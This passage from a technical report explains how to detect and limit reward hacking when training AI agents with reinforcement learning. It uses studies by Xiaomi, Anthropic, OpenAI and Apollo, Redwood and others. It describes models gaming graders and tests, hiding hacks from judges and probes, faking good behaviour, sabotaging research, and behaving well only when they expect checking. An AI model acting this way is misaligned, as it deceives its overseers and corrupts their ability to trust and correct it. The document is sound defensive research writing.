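Training in one domain can improve a model in another, even if their graders differ. In Xiaomi's experiments with the released training sets, reinforcement learning on rubric-graded knowledge work raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 37.1 to 52.8. That benchmark uses scripts to check command-line tasks, so the gain can't have come simply from learning to satisfy a rubric judge. Agents that process office files may practise many of the commands these tasks require. The result is based on one attempt per task. The CoreCraft agent's gain on Toolathlon is a similar case.

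Training on coding may also improve a model's performance on other tasks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes training on about 120,000 coding environments, after which the model did better on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Coding tasks teach an agent to gather information, act on it and check the result, and these skills are useful in other tasks. If the effect is large, a developer could train the model mostly with reliable tests and use judges only for what it can't learn from them.

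But some of what a model learns is tied to its training setup. Xiaomi trained its small model on coding tasks with four harnesses, the programs that give an agent its tools and manage its conversation. On Xiaomi's small coding benchmark, the model's score rose by an average of 7.4 points with those four harnesses and 3.9 points with three new ones. About half of the improvement carried over to the new harnesses, even though the tasks and the type of grader stayed the same. Less would probably carry over if the domain, tools and grader all changed at once.

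Xiaomi's released sets would allow a direct test of mixing graders. A developer could train the 9-billion-parameter model on all four sets together, with the same number of rollouts per domain as in the separate runs, and compare it with Xiaomi's four specialists on every benchmark. A second joint run could convert each rubric score to a pass or a fail and change nothing else. If the coding score changed between the joint runs, the cause would be the form of the rubric reward, since the coding tasks and tests would be the same. Each run would need several repetitions, because many of the differences in this section are only a few points.

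## Finding and limiting grader exploitation during training

A joint training run gives the developer a reward curve for each domain. A rising curve can mean that the agent is doing better work or that it has found a fault in the grader. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training with the weaker tests appeared to progress faster but produced the worse model. To distinguish real improvement from grader exploitation, a developer needs evidence other than the reward.

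### Comparing the reward with a second grader

The most direct check is a second grader whose scores never affect training. It should make different mistakes from the training grader. For a coding task, it could be tests the developer held back; for a memo, a different judge model or rubric criteria left out of the reward; and for a web task graded from screenshots, a database check. Because this grader scores only a small sample, it can cost much more per rollout than the training grader.

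EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed called djinn. It has 26 kinds of exploit, each with a grader that is vulnerable to it, plus one secure grader. An attempt that passes a vulnerable grader but fails the secure one has probably used the weakness.

Suppose a developer takes one rollout from each of 400 tasks every 50 updates and gives them to both graders.

| Update | Rewarded by the training grader | Accepted by the second grader | Rewarded, but rejected by the second grader |
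|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (42%) | 160 (40%) | 14 (8% of those rewarded) |
| 50 | 220 (55%) | 208 (52%) | 18 (8%) |
| 100 | 252 (63%) | 228 (57%) | 30 (12%) |
| 150 | 312 (78%) | 220 (55%) | 98 (31%) |

An alert works best on the last column. The rise to 12% at update 100 could be chance, so the developer should read the 30 disputed rollouts but needn't stop the run. By update 150, the reward has risen by another 15 percentage points while the second grader's pass rate has fallen slightly, so the developer should pause training on the affected tasks. It helps to set the threshold before the run starts, because people may be reluctant to pause once the reward curve looks good.

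The audit sample should include groups that the training program discards because every rollout passed. If every rollout of a task exploited the grader, the task would disappear from the training batches, and an audit of those batches would miss it.

The second grader also becomes less independent if the developer uses it to choose checkpoints or settings, because this favours models that happen to exploit its mistakes. Using separate tasks for the final evaluation reduces this problem.

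A public benchmark used as a second grader can also be exploited. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built to exploit benchmarks. It scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks. The researchers blame poor isolation between the agents and the systems that grade them. Because this agent was built to cheat, its scores don't show how often ordinary models do. A developer can reduce the risk by running the second grader on a separate machine after the agent has stopped.

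### Reading the rollouts that score highest

Experts should regularly read high-reward rollouts, choosing some at random and others because they look suspicious. Warning signs include a task that goes from almost never solved to always solved within a few updates, a successful rollout much shorter than earlier ones, and access to files or websites that the task doesn't require. The suspicious rollouts are more likely to reveal a new exploit, but only the random ones can be used to estimate an error rate, using the audit arithmetic described earlier.

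The experts need the whole record, because a copied solution may be correct and so not reveal the copying. The agent's written reasoning can help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A search of the reasoning alone would miss the other 28%.

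Automated searches can also miss whole collections of records. Anthropic's first search for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company found these transcripts later, while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. Before searching, a developer should list every place where the training system stores rollouts.

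### Repairing or removing a faulty task

Once an audit confirms an exploit, the developer can take the task out of the run, fix the grader or environment, and regrade stored rollouts to see how many earned an undeserved reward. Other tasks built by the same method may have the same fault, so they need checking. If the exploit has already become common, the developer may also have to return to an older checkpoint, because fixing the task stops further reinforcement but doesn't undo earlier updates.

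Every reward should be stored with the version of the grader that produced it. Otherwise, if a repair to the grader lowered the average reward from 0.78 to 0.55, the drop would look like a sudden loss of ability.

Such repairs can take up a large part of a training run. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. They audited rollouts throughout and made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The faults included reference solutions that agents could recover and tasks that gave some reward for a constant answer.

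### MiMo-V2.6's safeguards

Xiaomi began addressing grader exploitation before reinforcement learning. Early versions of MiMo tended to look for published fixes instead of repairing the code themselves. Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples in which the model recognises its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues the task properly. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this improved the model's behaviour, but gives no figures.

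Xiaomi then cleaned the coding environments. It removed build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal a solution, and kept each project's version history only up to the point where the task begins. It also restricted network access and told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions.

Next, a "hack agent" searched the cleaned environments for remaining weaknesses. It started from known exploits and found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training. Xiaomi fixed these and repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

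During training, Xiaomi regularly audited rollouts, and its groupwise grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the run for both models.

In a batch of 25,000 rollouts, 2% would be 500. The true number could be higher, because the 2% counts only hacks that the grader confirmed. If the grader caught half of all hacks, the true share would be 4%. Xiaomi doesn't report how many hacks its groupwise grader misses, and that grader is never run on groups in which every rollout passes.

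In October 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, claimed that answers remained in the version history of two-thirds of the coding tasks that Xiaomi released.

| | Xiaomi's figure | Vals AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Below 2% | Two-thirds |
| What it counts | Rollouts with confirmed hacking | Tasks whose history contains an answer |
| Where | Xiaomi's own training run | The released coding tasks |
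| What it leaves out | Hacks that the grader missed | Whether agents used the answers |

Both figures could be correct. If two-thirds of the tasks contained an answer and agents copied it in 3% of their attempts at those tasks, 2% of all attempts would involve hacking. The released tasks may also differ from those in the original run.

Vals AI's claim conflicts more directly with Xiaomi's account of its cleanup. If the released tasks went through the process that *MiMo-V2.6* describes, they should not have contained later versions of the code, and the hack agent should have found any that remained. Zarov and colleagues independently report reference solutions on a branch of the version history in Xiaomi's released coding environment. Their report supports the claim that the fault exists, but not the two-thirds figure. Developers should check every project's version history before training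 on these tasks.

### What models learn from exploitable graders

Reward hacking wastes training and may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Three studies differ on how far this effect spreads.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the broadest effect of reward hacking. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, they gave a pretrained model hints about reward hacking and trained it on coding environments Anthropic had used for real models. When the model learned to hack, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors, fake good behaviour and sabotage research. Later safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

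Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a narrower effect in August 2026. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", readily cheated on benchmarks but behaved no worse than the regular model on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

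The two experiments started from different models, which may explain part of the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a pretrained model, while Qi and colleagues used a version of Claude. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus may have treated cheating as an acceptable way to pass training, so learning to cheat did not make it malicious elsewhere. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

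The narrower result is only partly reassuring for agents. Coding agents often work with visible tests, and an office agent may have a numerical target. If either setting looks enough like a graded task, the behaviour could reappear in ordinary use. Developers should therefore test a model with and without a visible grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured a related tendency called reward-seeking, which they define as adjusting behaviour to whatever the model believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model may have learned one cheating habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns a reward.

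The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that graders prefer a particular coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy received documents with the preferences reversed. For a style *f*, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

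where *G* is what the grader prefers, *D* is what the other authority prefers and ¬*f* is the opposite style. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Using two opposing authorities helps to rule out the possibility that a model simply assumes everyone wants what the grader wants.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The effect also appeared in two tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more at the late checkpoint than at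 the early one. The second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

To check the measure, the researchers used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for the one based on Kimi K2.5, which had also learned hacking less strongly. These results suggest that hacking can increase reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints, however, don't show how a released model would behave after safety training.

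The kind of grader may also affect how models exploit it. Astral Codex Ten describes a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models learn to hack automated graders but only to flatter or subtly manipulate rubric-based ones. If models treat people more like rubric-based graders, their misbehaviour would be subtler with users than on benchmarks. This is a hypothesis, and the blog's author is unsure whether the post describes it correctly.

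### Penalising detected hacks

Fixing a grader removes the reward for an exploit, but the developer has to find the fault first. Until then, a monitor can look for hacks and change their rewards. The next table shows four ways to treat a detected hack in a group of eight rollouts that has two honest passes, one hack that passes and five failures.

| Treatment of the hack | Advantage of each honest pass | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each failure |
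|---|---|---|---|
| Leave its reward at 1 | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Remove it from the group | +0.71 | None | −0.29 |
| Set its reward to 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Set its reward to −1 | +0.875 | −1.125 | −0.125 |

Xiaomi uses the third method, which treats a hack like any other failure. The fourth discourages hacking more strongly, but the monitor's verdict then produces the largest-magnitude advantage in the group. If the monitor mistakes honest work for a hack, training strongly discourages that work. If it consistently misses one kind of hack, an agent has more to gain from learning that kind.

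Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested such penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Their main environment had medium and hard programming problems and a loophole that let the model interfere with its own tests. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. The two monitors were a judge model and a probe, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activations.

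In most runs, the model still learned to exploit the loophole. With the judge, it ended up only slightly better at programming than before training, and far worse than a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it ended up slightly worse than before training.

The judge failed partly because the model added a block of explanatory text after more of its hacks: 29% with the judge, compared with 5% without a monitor. The probe failed at first because the model used hacks that the probe already misclassified, and later because the model's internal activations changed in a way that lowered the probe's scores. The model learned this from the penalty alone, without seeing how the probe worked.

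Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors by randomly flipping correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. This fits Egashira and colleagues' results on random and systematic errors. A monitor's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicts how well it will work during training.

Whether hacking earns more reward than an honest attempt also depends on problem difficulty. Wong and colleagues considered a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and a model that solves 35% of problems. They put the expected reward at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A penalty of 3 points reproduces both figures if every attempt earns the half point for code that compiles. On those assumptions, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the success rate,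 so hacking earns more when *p* is below 20%. This may help explain why adding easier problems to training reduced hacking in their experiments.

Better monitors helped, but none of the changes worked everywhere. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict improved one judge model and made another worse. A probe trained on examples of the hack prevented hacking when the researchers repeated the runs that had supplied the examples. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the trained model's activations again shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. In two other environments, for medical advice and short biographies, some improved monitors held the amount of hacking at its level before training.

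These experiments used one small model that didn't write out its reasoning, so a larger agent might respond differently. They still support the objection that penalties can teach concealment. Højmark and colleagues take this objection further, arguing that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes its grader rewards. The model could then behave well whenever it expects someone to check.

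The objection also applies to Xiaomi's figure, because a low share of confirmed hacks could mean either that agents rarely hacked or that they learned to hack in ways the grader couldn't confirm. Comparing the groupwise grader with an audit that never affected the reward would help distinguish the two, but *MiMo-V2.6* reports no such comparison.

A developer can reduce the risk by basing penalties on evidence that the agent can't easily change, such as a log of the files it opened, rather than on its explanations. The developer should also keep at least one monitor and the agent's written reasoning out of the reward. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the agent may stop writing it down while continuing to hack. Mallen notes that Anthropic unintentionally trained against the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes.

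### Changing the instructions

Telling an agent not to hack takes almost no effort, but the effect varies. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

| Impossible task | Model | Without an instruction | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
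| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction lowered the rate in three of the four comparisons and raised it in the fourth. Even with the instruction, the newer model still hacked a fifth of the programming tasks. MIRI also reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning. These results come from testing finished models. During training, the reward works against the instruction by reinforcing any hack the grader accepts.

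Developers using the opposite approach, inoculation prompting, tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The aim is to stop hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, rather than to stop the hacking itself. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, the model still learned to hack, but IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. Anthropic says it already uses the method when training Claude. The method may work because a permitted hack doesn't teach the model to disobey. Astral Codex Ten points to an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote insecure code for a security class did not become malicious more generally.

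The wording of a prompt about reward hacking can range from an open invitation to a warning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five versions. In one, the model is asked to hack so that researchers can find faults in the environment. In another, hacking is described as something only dangerously misaligned AIs would do.

Permission to hack may also increase hacking. EleutherAI found that Qwen models learned to reward-hack very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks. GPT-OSS models got better at exploits they had not trained on, whether or not the prompt asked for them. Inoculation could therefore protect a model's wider behaviour but leave it with less practice at the real task, and how much practice it loses may differ between model families.

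Teaching the model beforehand that hacking is acceptable also does not seem to be enough. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then had them practise on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes shaping what a model learns from any hacks that remain. The developer would try to make the model more likely to learn a limited, harmless desire for reward than a more dangerous motive, such as seeking long-term power. The model would still seek reward, so the developer would have to keep checking how it behaves when it believes nobody is grading it.
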